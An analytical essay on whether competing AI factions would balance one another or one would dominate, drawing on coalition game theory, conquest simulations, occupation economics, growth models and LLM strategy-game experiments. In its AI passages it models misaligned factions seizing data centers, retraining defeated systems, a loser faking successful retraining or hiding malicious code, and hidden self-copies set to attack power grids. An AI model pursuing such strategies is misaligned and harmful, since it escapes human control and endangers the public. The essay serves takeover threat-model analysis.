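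In the basic model, a state is safe only if it can turn some losing coalition into a winning one. Suppose four states have 100, 100, 90 and 10 units of power, so that a coalition needs more than 150 to win. Any two of the three large states have enough, but none has enough alone, even with the smallest state's help. The smallest state is therefore useless as an ally, and the others can divide it among themselves. The three large states are then safe from each other, since each is still useful as an ally to the other two.

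The smallest state would be safe if the four states had strengths of 140, 80, 70 and 10. The middle two would have 150 together, exactly half the total, so they would need the smallest state's 10 to beat the largest. But if the largest lost just 5 to the second, the middle two would have 155 and could win without the smallest. A small shift between two stronger states can therefore end a weak state's safety. Humans who relied on being useful to one side in a contest between AI factions could lose their position in the same way.

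A threatened state can also save itself by giving up some of its resources. Suppose three states have 120, 100 and 80 units of resources, and the first two plan to attack the third. The third can give 30 units to the strongest, leaving the three with 150, 100 and 50. The strongest accepts because it could not safely have gained more by attacking. Its partner would never have let it exceed 150, since it could then take everything.

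The distribution of resources is now fixed. The two weaker states together have exactly half of the resources, so they can't defeat the strongest, and it can't defeat them if they unite. The strongest could defeat either one with the other's help, but the helper would refuse to let it gain anything, so it has no reason to fight.

A balance among three states is fragile when the strongest holds exactly half of all resources, such as 150 out of 300. If that state grows by 1 percent while the other two stand still, it has 151.5 out of 301.5, which is more than half, and can absorb them both. Ordeshook and colleagues address this by adding economic growth, preventive war, geography and the costs of war to the model.

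In the basic model, two is also the least safe number of powers, because both survive only if they are exactly equal. Waltz thought two was the safest. The conclusions differ largely because Waltz's powers can respond to a threat by arming, which the model rules out by fixing total resources.

### Bargaining when promises may not hold

R. Harrison Wagner built a related model in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (1986). Wars take time in this model, so a bystander can step in before an attacker grows too strong. Wagner found that systems of two to five powers could all be stable, and that three was in one sense the most stable number. Powell and Niou pointed out to Wagner that a victim would do better to hand over just enough to bring one attacker up to half, as in the example above.

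States in these models know exactly who would win a war, but in Robert Powell's model they know only their chances of winning and can bargain before they fight. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) supports neither side in the dispute over whether an even or a lopsided distribution of power is more peaceful. In the model, war is least likely when the existing division of territory matches what each side could expect to win by fighting.

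Powell's later book, *In the Shadow of Power* (1999), adds a third state that can join either side or wait. It finds no general tendency to balance. The third state can do better by waiting or by joining the stronger side for a share of the gains.

The book also explains why a power may attack a rival that has offered it a good deal. Suppose two powers divide an income of 100 a year for two years. If they fight now, the winner takes all the income in both years, and the war costs each side 10. The stronger power has an 80 percent chance of winning, so it can expect 150 from fighting, after costs.

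If a stronger but declining power's chance of winning a war will fall to 20 percent by next year, its rival could then expect 70 from a war and would leave it at most 30. Even if the rival gives up the whole 100 this year, the declining power gets only 130 over the two years, so it attacks. The rival would gladly promise it more next year, but nobody could enforce the promise. If the declining power's chance will fall only to 70 percent, it can count on at least 60 next year, and a generous offer now is enough to keep the peace.

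Sudden jumps in AI capability could create an extreme form of this problem. Inspecting one another's code would help AI factions here only if a growing faction could not later rewrite the code that bound it.

### Simulated worlds of conquest

Game theorists usually start with a handful of large states. In 1977, Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka instead simulated a map of hexagons on which small states could form alliances, attack weaker neighbors and annex their land. Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll extended the model in *Exploring Realpolitik* (1990). Some simulations ended in a universal empire and others with several surviving states, so power politics alone guaranteed neither outcome.

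Lars-Erik Cederman's *Emergent Actors in World Politics* (1997) simulates a world that starts as a 20-by-20 grid of small states, some of them predators and the rest not seeking to expand. In each period, states receive random amounts of resources for attack and defense. A predator attacks a neighbor if its overall advantage is large enough, and conquers it if its local advantage is also large enough.

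Defensive alliances and strong defenses, which many theorists expect to preserve a balance, made a single hegemon more likely. Lazer, who reviewed the book, explains that both slowed the growth of all the predators. If one still reached a critical size, no rival empire could stop it. With weaker defenses, several predators could grow large enough to check one another.

Lazer calls this finding elegant but doubts that it applies to a system that already has a few great powers. The model also leaves out mountains, seas and ethnic differences, and Lazer warns that small changes to a simulation can alter its results. For AI, the finding would matter most early on. Restrictions that held back most factions could be dangerous if one faction escaped them while its potential rivals were still small.

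Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, used a later conquest model to study overconfidence. They began with 50 states on a grid of 30 by 30 provinces and gave each a fixed tendency to overrate or underrate its own strength. At every step, each state did the following:

1. It collected one unit of resources from each of its provinces.
2. It picked the neighbor it was most likely to beat, and attacked if it thought its chance was above 50 percent.
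3. It divided its resources among all its wars, including those that others had started.
4. If it won, it took one province. Provinces that were cut off from their capital, or whose capital fell, became independent.

In a simulation by Johnson and colleagues, each run stopped when one state was left or when 50 steps had passed without fighting. Most of the 200 runs ended with a single state. The survivors tended to be moderately overconfident. Overconfident states lost many wars, but they fought so many that a few of them won several in a row early on, and the extra provinces gave them the resources for further conquests. Several neighbors also tended to attack the same weak state at once, without planning to, which forced it to split its defenses. The model had no defensive alliances, which Johnson and colleagues say could have protected weak states.

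Conquest can also come in bursts. *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size* (Cederman 2001) compares a system of states to a sandpile, where most falling grains have little effect but one occasionally starts an avalanche. When the advantage shifts toward attackers, one state conquers a neighbor and grows stronger, which can make further conquests possible. The chain stops when the remaining states can deter the conqueror or it can no longer supply its armies. Such a system can look stable for a long time while becoming vulnerable to a large collapse. Cederman built the model to explain why real wars follow a similar pattern, with many small wars and very few enormous ones, but he acknowledges that other processes can produce the same pattern.

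### A simulation checked against history

*War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) compares a simulation with the historical record of Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BC to AD 1500. In the model, small communities fight and absorb one another. War favors communities with institutions that hold large groups together, and it intensifies as military technology, especially horse warfare, spreads from the Eurasian steppe.

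Turchin and colleagues' model explained two-thirds of the variation in where and when large-scale societies arose, according to *Can math explain history*. They report that it explained only 16 percent without the spread of military technology. This is good evidence that war helped create large states. But the model was tested on where large states existed, which barely distinguishes a region shared by five great powers from one ruled by a single empire.

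*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett, 2022) simulated the same centuries with states that could conquer, lose territory and collapse. To match the historical record, Bennett had to specify when and where several advances in warfare and farming occurred. A forecast about AI would need the same details for inventions that nobody has made yet.

### Why the models disagree

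Much of the disagreement between models comes from what they assume happens to the winner of a war. Suppose two states have ten provinces each, and each war moves one province from the loser to the winner until one state has all 20. The number of wars this takes depends on how past gains affect a state's chance of winning the next war.

| A state's chance of winning the next war | Average number of wars until one state has everything |
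|---|---|
| Its own share of the provinces | 21 |
| Always 50 percent | 100 |
| Its opponent's share of the provinces | About 556,000 |

In the first row, spoils add to a state's strength. In the last, each gain makes further gains harder, perhaps because third parties help the losing side or because a large state struggles to hold what it has. One state eventually wins in all three cases because the rules don't let a state return after it loses its last province. We therefore learn little from a single winner in such a model unless we also know how long it took to win.

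Whether states can split matters just as much. In the model by Johnson and colleagues, provinces break away only as a result of war, so under the model's rules, a state that conquers the whole map can't lose any of it. In the simulation of Europe and China by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, border territories can secede, so no conquest is final.

Seas and mountains also hold conquerors back in that simulation, whereas the basic coalition model assumes a state can use all its resources anywhere. This assumption may be unrealistic for states, but it could be reasonable for AI factions that fight mainly through computer networks.

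The outcome also depends on how much size helps in battle. *A Life-Cycle Model of Human Social Groups Produces a U-Shaped Distribution* simulates groups whose chance of victory rises in proportion to their size. The simulation produces many small groups, a few very large ones and little in between, and this pattern lasts for hundreds of simulated years. If strength rose with the square of size, as it may in modern warfare, the large groups should pull ahead sooner and further. A side with 60 percent of the combined forces would then win about 69 percent of the time instead of 60.

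The models conflict most clearly about alliances. In the coalition model, which starts with a few powers that can all see who is close to winning, alliances save states. In *Emergent Actors*, alliances help the eventual hegemon by keeping its potential rivals small. Both results could be right for different stages, with alliances protecting states more once several great powers exist.

One state can dominate without absorbing all the others. The Strategist's *Modelling the Trump effect* describes a 2018 simulation in which competition produced one rich, long-lived hegemon, a few middle powers that together could not match it, and many short-lived small states.

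### Language models in games of conquest and diplomacy

The agents in all these simulations follow fixed rules. Language models can negotiate, lie and change their plans, so games between them might seem a more direct test of how AI factions would behave.

In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy, Paech and colleagues had language models play Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War. Seven powers compete for 34 supply centers, and a player needs 18 to win. In the main tests, one model played France for 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model. Play stopped in the game year 1925 even if nobody had won.

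Other players usually became less friendly toward a power as its army grew, as a balance-of-power theorist would expect. OpenAI's o3 was an exception and stayed on good terms with the others despite its large armies. It beat Kimi-K2, another strong model, by a clear margin when players could not talk, but its lead was much smaller when they could, and could easily have been due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that good relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies.

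How often a player won, and so overturned the balance of power, depended heavily on the prompt. Devstral-Small, playing France, won three of ten games with the basic prompt and nine of ten with a prompt that told it to attack constantly and described defensive moves as wasted.

*Age of LLM* (2026) reports 54 matches between pairs drawn from 15 models, in which each player sees only part of the map. About 85 percent ended in a nuclear victory, and conquest by conventional forces was rare. The players negotiated a great deal but agreed on peace only once. The prompt pushed them to seek victory, and the rules let a player launch in secret before the other could respond. *Age of LLM* attributes the results largely to those rules rather than to a failure by the models to understand deterrence. Because the game has only two players, it can't show whether others would unite against the leader.

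In *CivBench* (2026), language models won three of 23 games of the strategy game Civilization VI. Claude Opus 4.6 won two of eight, Gemini 3.1 Pro one of six, and GPT-5.4 none of eight. These results are better evidence of how well the models play than of how balances of power behave. A player can win Civilization through science or culture while all its rivals survive, so winning does not necessarily mean dominating them.

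In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) used a game with little more than one decision: in each period, agents chose whether to attack or do nothing. An agent's payoff was highest if it attacked while the others did nothing, and lowest if it did nothing while another agent attacked. Four models played 80 games under each of four conditions.

| Condition | Games that ended in war |
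|---|---|
| Two agents, who don't know how long the game will last | 65% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents, who know that the game has ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents, who can exchange public messages | 42.5% |

The second row shows that war was more common with three agents than with two, possibly just because a third agent is one more that might attack. If each agent attacked as often as in the two-agent games, and independently of the others, about 79 percent of three-agent games would end in war. With three agents, their private reasoning also turned more toward striking first, so extra fear may have contributed.

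Non-binding messages between the agents still reduced war, which is mildly encouraging for rivals that could also verify each other's promises. But each game ended with the first attack, so no agent could grow stronger through conquest or help a victim. Chupilkin warns against applying the results directly to states. Applying them to AI factions is risky for a different reason, because the agents had only the goals in their prompt, while misaligned systems would have their own.

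A better test of whether rival AIs keep one another in check would put several equally capable models in a long game with no prize for finishing first. The models could form alliances, keep what they conquered, and lose it again to secession. If the same models produced a lasting balance when conquest yielded little and a single winner when it yielded a lot, the gains from conquest would predict the outcome better than the models' skill at diplomacy.

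## Whether conquest pays, and what AI would change

Conquest leads to hegemony only if its gains are *cumulative*, meaning that each victory leaves the winner better able to win the next. Qin's gains were cumulative because it could tax and conscript the people it conquered. Political scientists disagree about whether a modern conqueror could do the same.

### What Germany took from occupied Europe

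In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) studied five occupations of industrial societies: Germany's occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War and of Western Europe in the Second, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923, the Japanese empire before 1945, and the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe. He concluded that conquering a modern society can pay if the conqueror is ruthless. A modern economy produces far more than its people need to survive, so a conqueror can take more. Few of its people grow their own food, so an occupier can make them choose between working and starving. Modern communications and transport also help the occupier find and punish resisters.

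Liberman roughly estimates that an unwilling subject country adds about half as much to a conqueror's economic strength as a committed ally would. He found that conquest paid poorly in Belgium during the First World War and at first in the Ruhr, in his view because the occupiers were not ruthless enough.

Occupied France shows how much a conqueror can take. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, report that French payments to Germany rose from about 20 percent of national output in 1940 to 37 percent in 1941 and 55 percent in 1943. The official output figures miss much of the black market, so the true shares were somewhat lower.

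Germany could get most of this without seizing it by force. It charged France 20 million marks a day for the occupation, far more than the occupation cost, and set an exchange rate that made French goods cheap for Germans. The French government raised the money through taxes, borrowing and newly created francs, and the Germans spent it on French goods. Like Qin, Germany took over a state that could already tax its people.

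Scherner and White write in *Paying for Hitler's War* that money from abroad covered between a quarter and a third of Germany's war costs. France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output, while Denmark delivered only about a tenth. Scherner and White attribute this difference to politics.

Germany was even more brutal in Eastern Europe but gained less per person there, partly because the East was poorer. The Wilson Center's *Occupied Economies*, which presents a book by the historians Hein Klemann and Sergei Kudryashov, adds that Germany kept western factories running but plundered the East, which wrecked the economies there and led to partisan warfare. Ruthlessness therefore yielded the most where the occupier left the economy working and people could gain by cooperating.

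### Why conquest may no longer pay

Liberman's calculation left out the costs of the war itself and of retaliation by other states. Alex Danchev objected in *Vassals can be good for you* (Times Higher Education, 1996) that this makes the profits misleading. Germany's invasion of Belgium brought Britain into the First World War, and Japan's expansion led to a war with the much stronger United States. Liberman agrees that such costs usually make conquest unprofitable, but his narrower finding implies that a conqueror who avoided retaliation could keep growing.

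In *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (1999), Stephen Brooks questions the narrower finding too, because Liberman could study only countries that conquerors had managed to occupy. Britain might have been much harder to exploit than France, for the same reasons that made it harder to invade. This is a fair criticism, but conquerors also choose their targets. A conqueror that starts with the countries easiest to hold may do as well at first as Liberman's figures suggest, and worse later.

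Brooks also disputes the Soviet case, the only one from after 1945. The Soviet Union took a great deal from East Germany just after the war, but by 1988 an official estimate put its subsidies to its Eastern European allies at $17 billion a year. Liberman replies that these allies spent more than that on their own armies, which served Soviet purposes. Brooks doubts that those armies would have been loyal in a war.

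In the same article, which led to the book *Producing Security* (2005), Brooks argues that changes in production have made advanced countries less worth conquering, even if their people do not resist:

- Much of their wealth is in people's skills. Some skilled people will flee, and machines are less useful without the workers who know how to run them.
- New ideas need investors, who will avoid a country where the ruler may confiscate their money.
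- An occupier has to watch its workers for shirking, but it is hard to tell whether an engineer is shirking or thinking, and close supervision discourages innovation.
- Production is spread across countries. A conqueror that captures a factory making car transmissions still has to get the engines and bodies from somewhere else.
- Companies can buy foreign firms and resources, which gives their home country much of what conquest would.

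These arguments are plausible but mostly deductive. Brooks acknowledges that nobody has conquered a highly advanced country since production changed in these ways, so there is no strong direct test.

They also do not explain why rich countries don't seize the Persian Gulf's oil, which can't be moved out of a conqueror's reach and takes few skilled workers to extract. *Crude Calculations* (Coe and Markowitz 2021) argues that higher productivity has two opposite effects on the profit from conquest. A more productive country needs fewer soldiers and machines to win, but each of them could have produced more at home. The second effect has grown faster because most investment in innovation since at least 1950 has gone to civilian technology. The paper estimates what the United States and Iraq would earn from conquering the Gulf's oil, and finds that higher productivity made conquest less profitable.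 Conquest could have become more profitable if innovation had mostly improved weapons.

Distance also reduces the return on conquest. The economist Kenneth Boulding argued in *Conflict and Defense* (1962) that a state's strength falls as it operates farther from home. Suppose a state has a strength of 100 at home and loses 5 for every 100 kilometers. At 1,000 kilometers it has 50 left, too little to conquer a state whose home strength is 60.

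### Russia's war in Ukraine

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is the best recent test of these arguments. Ukraine's economy produced about $200 billion in 2021, and Russia holds about a fifth of the country's territory. If Russia had captured a fifth of the economy intact and taken half of its output, close to the largest share that Germany took from France, it would have gained about $20 billion a year. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that Russia's annual military spending rose from about $66 billion in 2021 to $149 billion in 2024, an increase about four times as large as that hypothetical gain. Western governments also froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves.

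Russia captured much less than a fifth of Ukraine's working economy. The fighting wrecked Mariupol's two big steelworks, and millions of Ukrainians fled. Russia took the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, Europe's largest, with little damage in March 2022, but the plant supplied no electricity to the grid between that September and the end of 2025.

Behind the front, events fit Liberman's view fairly well. Ukrainians have sabotaged railways and killed some officials who worked for the occupiers, but Russia has kept control through detention and surveillance. It even conscripted men from occupied Donetsk and Luhansk to fight other Ukrainians. Most of Russia's losses came from Ukraine's army, foreign weapons and sanctions, all of which Liberman's calculation leaves out.

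The war in Ukraine is a weaker test of Brooks's argument, because the occupied regions depended mainly on coal, steel and farming. Distance doesn't explain much either, since Ukraine borders Russia, although Russian columns ran short of fuel on the way to Kyiv. The war also shows that states may attempt conquest even when it does not pay. Vladimir Putin wanted to control Ukraine for reasons other than money, and he probably expected a short war.

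### How a small change can turn a loss into a gain

These considerations fit into a simple formula:

Net return = (assets seized × usable share) − (costs of war, occupation and resistance)

Suppose a contender with a strength of 110 fights four rivals, each with a strength of 100, one at a time. In each conquest it loses 25 to the war, 10 to the occupation and 10 to resistance, or 45 in total. If it can use 40 percent of what it captures, it gains 40, for a net loss of 5. At 50 percent, Liberman's rough figure, its net gain is 5.

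| Usable share | Net return per conquest | Strength after one conquest | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −5 | 105 | 100 | 95 |
| 50% | +5 | 115 | 120 | 125 |
| 100% | +55 | 165 | 220 | 275 |
| *Combined strength of remaining rivals* | | *300* | *200* | *100* |

In the first row, the contender is weaker than its last rival by the time they meet. In the second, it can beat that rival, but the remaining rivals could have stopped it at any point before then by uniting. In the third, after only two conquests, it is stronger than all its remaining rivals combined.

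The example keeps costs constant. A growing contender would probably win later wars more cheaply, which would widen the difference between the rows. But occupation costs continue every year, and if they rise as Gilpin expects, a conquest that pays at first may not pay later.

### What a defeated AI would be worth

No AI faction has conquered another, so estimates of these terms for AI rest mostly on reasoning, with some evidence about hardware and software.

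**Chips and power plants.** There is good evidence that a winner could use captured chips, since cloud companies already rent the same chips to one customer after another, and each runs its own models on them. A faction that captured a working data center could delete the loser and run copies of itself there, so the usable share might be close to 100 percent. Brooks's point about dispersed production applies over a longer period, because chips wear out or become obsolete. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. If a faction captured data centers but not this supply chain, its gains would shrink after a few years.

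A winner could also copy the loser's software, including any research it contained. Copying a model takes few resources, but the owner keeps the original, and a copy the thief uses still has its old goals. Stealing a model therefore weakens a rival less than capturing its chips would, and is more like the ways a faction can grow without conquest.

Instead of deleting a defeated system, the winner could retrain it to pursue the winner's goals. Developers routinely change how a model behaves with far less computing than its original training took. Retraining is much less certain to replace the goals of a capable system that resists the change. But the winner needs to take this risk only if the loser has abilities that the winner can't reproduce in copies of itself.

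**Labor.** Most of Brooks's objections concern people, and they largely disappear if the winner replaces the loser with copies of itself. Copies with the same goals have no reason to flee or shirk, and they don't need an investor's trust. This would reduce the costs of occupation and resistance and raise the share of what was captured that the winner could use. The argument is based on how such systems might work, and it fails if copies come to have different goals.

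The winner may still need human workers to run power stations and chip factories, at least until robots can do so. The workers' ability to strike may not give them much leverage, because the experience of occupied France suggests that a ruthless occupier can get a great deal of work out of unwilling people.

A losing faction could wipe its data and wreck its chips before the winner took them. There are precedents in wars between states. Brooks writes that Kuwaiti banks moved their cash abroad electronically before Iraqi troops could take it in 1990. The next year, retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells.

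In the example above, a contender that can use half of what it captures makes a loss if the victim destroys more than a tenth of its own assets. If the contender can use 90 percent, the victim has to destroy more than half. Deleting software might take seconds, but ruining a large data center would take longer unless the victim had prepared in advance. A faction that could prove it had prepared might deter an attack, and might also get better terms in a negotiated merger.

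The loser could hide malicious code in the hardware it surrendered, or pretend that retraining had worked. Around 2010 the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges in an Iranian nuclear plant while showing the operators normal readings, so machinery can fail for some time before anyone finds the cause. A careful winner would isolate and test what it captured before relying on it. Any estimate of how long that would take is a guess, but the winner's remaining rivals could use the delay to unite.

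Even a faction that fought mainly through computer networks would need people or robots on site to capture a building. But the argument in *Crude Calculations* suggests that conquest would become more profitable if the same advances in AI improved both research and weapons, because the investment that made a faction more productive would also make it better at fighting. Still, chips used in a conflict can't be used for research, so a faction that was already growing quickly might prefer to wait.

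On balance, AI factions could probably use the gains from one conquest to make further conquests more easily than modern states can. The main uncertainty is whether losers could destroy their hardware before it was captured. If they usually could, AI factions might gain even less from conquest than states do.

### Retaliation and nuclear weapons

Even a very profitable conquest may not be worth the risk of retaliation. In the example, a contender that can use half of what it captures grows from 110 to 115 with its first conquest. If the attack carries a 5 percent chance that retaliation will destroy the contender, its expected strength falls to about 109, and it would do better to stay at peace. A contender that can use everything it captures grows to 165, so it could accept a risk of destruction of up to one in three and still come out ahead on average.

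Nuclear weapons can make that risk high enough to deter almost anyone. A nuclear war could destroy the power plants and chip factories that both sides wanted, and no AI could run for long without them. As long as governments control these weapons, as they do today, an AI faction would have to consider how those governments might respond to an attack on a rival. A faction could also build its own way to retaliate, such as copies hidden in many countries that would attack power grids if they lost contact with the main system. The protection fails if an attacker can find those copies first, or disable the weapons before anyone can use them.

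## Whether an early lead grows or is copied away

A faction could also become dominant without attacking anyone, by growing faster than its rivals for long enough. Its rivals could keep up only by growing just as fast on their own or by copying the leader's discoveries.

### How growth can widen a lead

If everyone grows at the same percentage rate, shares never change. Two factions with strengths of 60 and 40 that double every year reach 120 and 80 after one year, and the larger one always has 60 percent of the total. National economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history. Tom Davidson explains in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that an American economy eight times the size of Britain's stays eight times as large if both grow at the same rate.

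To describe increasing returns, Forethought uses a simple equation in which the growth rate is proportional to output:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y₀* / (1 − *kY₀t*)

Here *Y₀* is output at the start, *t* is time and *k* sets the pace. As time passes, the denominator shrinks toward zero and output rises toward infinity. A real economy would run short of energy or materials first, so the equation can describe only the period before that happens.

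The factions that start at 60 and 40 now move apart. Times in the table are fractions of how long the larger faction's output would take to become infinite.

| Time elapsed | Larger faction | Smaller faction | Larger faction's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50% | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90% | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99% | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The smaller faction's growth also keeps speeding up. It follows the same curve as the leader after a fixed delay, but that delay leaves it weaker relative to the leader as growth accelerates. If every faction doubles in strength once a year, one that is three months behind faces a leader about 1.2 times as strong. If they double once a month, the leader is eight times as strong.

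### Whether growth would speed up

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, had earlier argued that growth could exceed 30 percent a year. For most of history, higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. The growth rate of the world economy took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. Around 1880, people in richer countries began having fewer children as output rose, which broke this feedback loop. AI that could replace workers and researchers might restore it, because output could pay for more AI. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain.

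Many economists doubt that AI will cause explosive growth, because a few slow tasks can hold up everything else. If AI does 90 percent of a job instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the job gets done only ten times faster. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites work by Jones and Tonetti showing that automation leads to explosive growth only if it removes every such "weak link," and argues that human checking of AI work will be the last one removed. It also cites Acemoglu's 2025 estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years.

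These doubts are stronger for an economy in which humans stay in charge. Acemoglu's estimate assumes that many tasks are very hard to automate, but AI factions able to compete for dominance would presumably have learned to do most of them. A misaligned faction also wouldn't wait for human approval, although it would still have to check its own work.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes another way AI research could slow down. It models a loop in which AI systems improve AI. More capable systems can take over more kinds of research, but only systems that need less compute let the same chips run more automated researchers. Growth slows if each round of progress contributes less to research than the next round requires. If a leader kept making its systems more capable but no more efficient to run, its progress would therefore slow.

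Physical growth may also start slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts this because humans would have to help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots. If software progress slowed before robots became common, rivals might match the leader's AI before its lead in factories grew too large to close.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

If growth accelerates, a country might gain a decisive strategic advantage through its economy alone. Forethought sets aside military intervention and considers four objections to this idea.

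The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it, because the larger bloc grows faster. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States and its allies already have that much. The United States might also pass half alone. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar increase would give the United States about 70 percent. A 25 percent share can't rise eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives 73 percent.

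No country makes everything it needs, however. To produce advanced chips on its own, the United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows about printing them. Forethought replies that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. The leader could also separate from its partners gradually, or threaten a break to get terms that preserved its lead. If output doubled every year or faster, the leader would soon recover the loss. The claim that the leader's share would stay the same assumes that a break would hurt both sides about equally. A country that led in software but imported its machinery might lose more than its partners.

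Forethought is least sure how to answer the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly by adopting techniques others had developed. Advanced AI could spread technology even faster, because most of the world's workers and factories are outside any one country. American companies would earn a lot by using their AI systems to teach German workers to build better robots. Those robots, and the robots they went on to build, would then be in Germany. Washington could ban such sales, but American companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors.

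The essay tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the others, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop the others from copying it. That effort might come from a small group that had seized power, or from a bloc of democracies that extended today's export controls on AI chips.

An AI faction might find it easier than a human state to keep its technology from rivals. Its copies would have no reason to sell the technology for private gain, and it would have no voters who objected to forgoing the income from sales. But it would still reveal something about its methods whenever it sold a product or directed a human workforce.

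The last objection is that the leaders would set a dangerous precedent. Suppose 100 people each control an equal share of the economy. Any 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. If the process continued, the survivors would number 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2. Most members of the first bloc would eventually lose, so they might prefer that nobody start.

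Forethought gives several reasons why this fear might not stop them. Some people would take the risk, as coup plotters do. A shared ideology could hold the bloc together, or its members could use AI to make binding promises never to split. And if the bloc is a single country, its government can prevent half the economy from breaking away.

The precedent might therefore deter an alliance of AI factions but not a single faction. If three factions planned to outgrow two others, each of the three would have to wonder whether it would be outgrown next, as partners in a conquering coalition wonder whether they will be conquered next.

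### Space and the case of a single company

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest of the solar system would have an enormous advantage. Forethought doubts that a race for the solar system's resources would necessarily create a dominant power. A country with 60 percent of the world economy might get only 60 percent of them, leaving its share unchanged. It could get nearly all of them if the first to arrive could keep others out, but nobody knows whether that would be possible.

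A temporary lead could more easily become permanent in space. Suppose a country has grown to 90 percent of the world economy because its technology is better. Once it reaches the limits of what technology can do, others can catch up. But if it has already claimed 90 percent of the solar system's resources, matching its technology won't give them an equal share.

Forethought also considers whether one company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, then enough physical capital to produce more than everyone else. The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital, so a company that began with $1 trillion would need nine doublings to pass that figure. This would take nine months if its capital doubled every month, or about nine years at the yearly doubling Forethought originally expected soon after AGI. In a later note, Forethought considers faster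 growth more plausible if AI software has already improved dramatically by then.

A company resembles an AI faction more than a country does, because it can coordinate better and leak less. It also has the same early weakness, since governments would have strong reason to intervene before its industry could support a military that rivaled theirs.

### Whether copying would dry up

When followers learn of and copy each discovery a few months after the leader makes it, they stay a fixed time behind. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how developers with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power stay only a short time behind them.

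One way followers can catch up is by reproducing the leaders' innovations. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and within months several other developers had their own, some trained with several times less computing. Just knowing that something is possible helps. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

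Another method is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers used outputs from DeepSeek-R1 to train smaller models. On a mathematics test, DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3 percent, a smaller model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 83.9 percent. On a harder test, the smallest model scored only 29 percent, against 80 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing a follower needs several times over, but probably not tenfold. Anthropic says its Chinese competitors have stayed close by distilling American models and exploiting loopholes in export controls.

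Both methods could become less useful once AI does most of the research. A leader could keep its best models to itself, leaving followers no outputs to train on. With ten times as many chips, it could also run far more AI researchers than a follower could, so its lead might widen even if its chip advantage stayed the same. Copying also takes time, and Epoch AI notes that even a follower who instantly understood every innovation would need perhaps three months for a new training run. If capabilities doubled every month, that delay alone would leave the follower with one-eighth of the leader's capabilities.

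But followers would also have AI researchers, and faster research might shorten training runs. Anyone who stole the leader's model would get its ability to do research as well as its past discoveries, but would still need chips to run it. Diffusion would probably weaken under these conditions, but it is unlikely to stop while the leader trades with others or lets outsiders use its systems.

### Why many industries settle at a few firms

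Markets offer many more examples of rivals pulling ahead and falling back than the history of states does. Some industries have thousands of firms and a few have only one, but many large industries settle at a handful.

*Scale economies* are one reason an early lead can grow. Suppose designing an airliner costs $10 billion and building each plane costs another $50 million. A firm that sells 200 planes spends $100 million on each, while one that sells 1,000 spends $60 million and can drive the smaller firm out. But a firm that sells 2,000 spends $55 million, only slightly less. The savings shrink as firms grow, so two large manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus can both survive.

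This suggests that an industry has room for more firms as its market grows. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton explained why it often doesn't. A sunk cost is money a firm can't recover if it leaves the industry. If entering costs each firm 10, a market that can repay 100 in total supports ten firms, and a market ten times as large supports a hundred. But where research or advertising wins customers, firms spend more as the market grows. If each firm must spend 100 in the larger market, that market still supports only ten.

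Sutton's theory fits AI well. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments, and the best open models that can run on a personal computer's graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier. A company therefore can't rely on one good model for long and has to keep spending. The theory explains why there should be few firms at the frontier, but it does not imply that there should be only one.

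Concentration can also rise by chance. In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's percentage growth is random and does not depend on its size. If many firms start out equal and each has an even chance every year of growing by 25 percent or shrinking by 20 percent, the largest tenth will have about 38 percent of all sales after 20 years, even though no firm is better than any other. Later studies found that small firms that survive tend to grow faster than large ones, which slows this process. Such luck can make a faction dominant but does not help it stay dominant.

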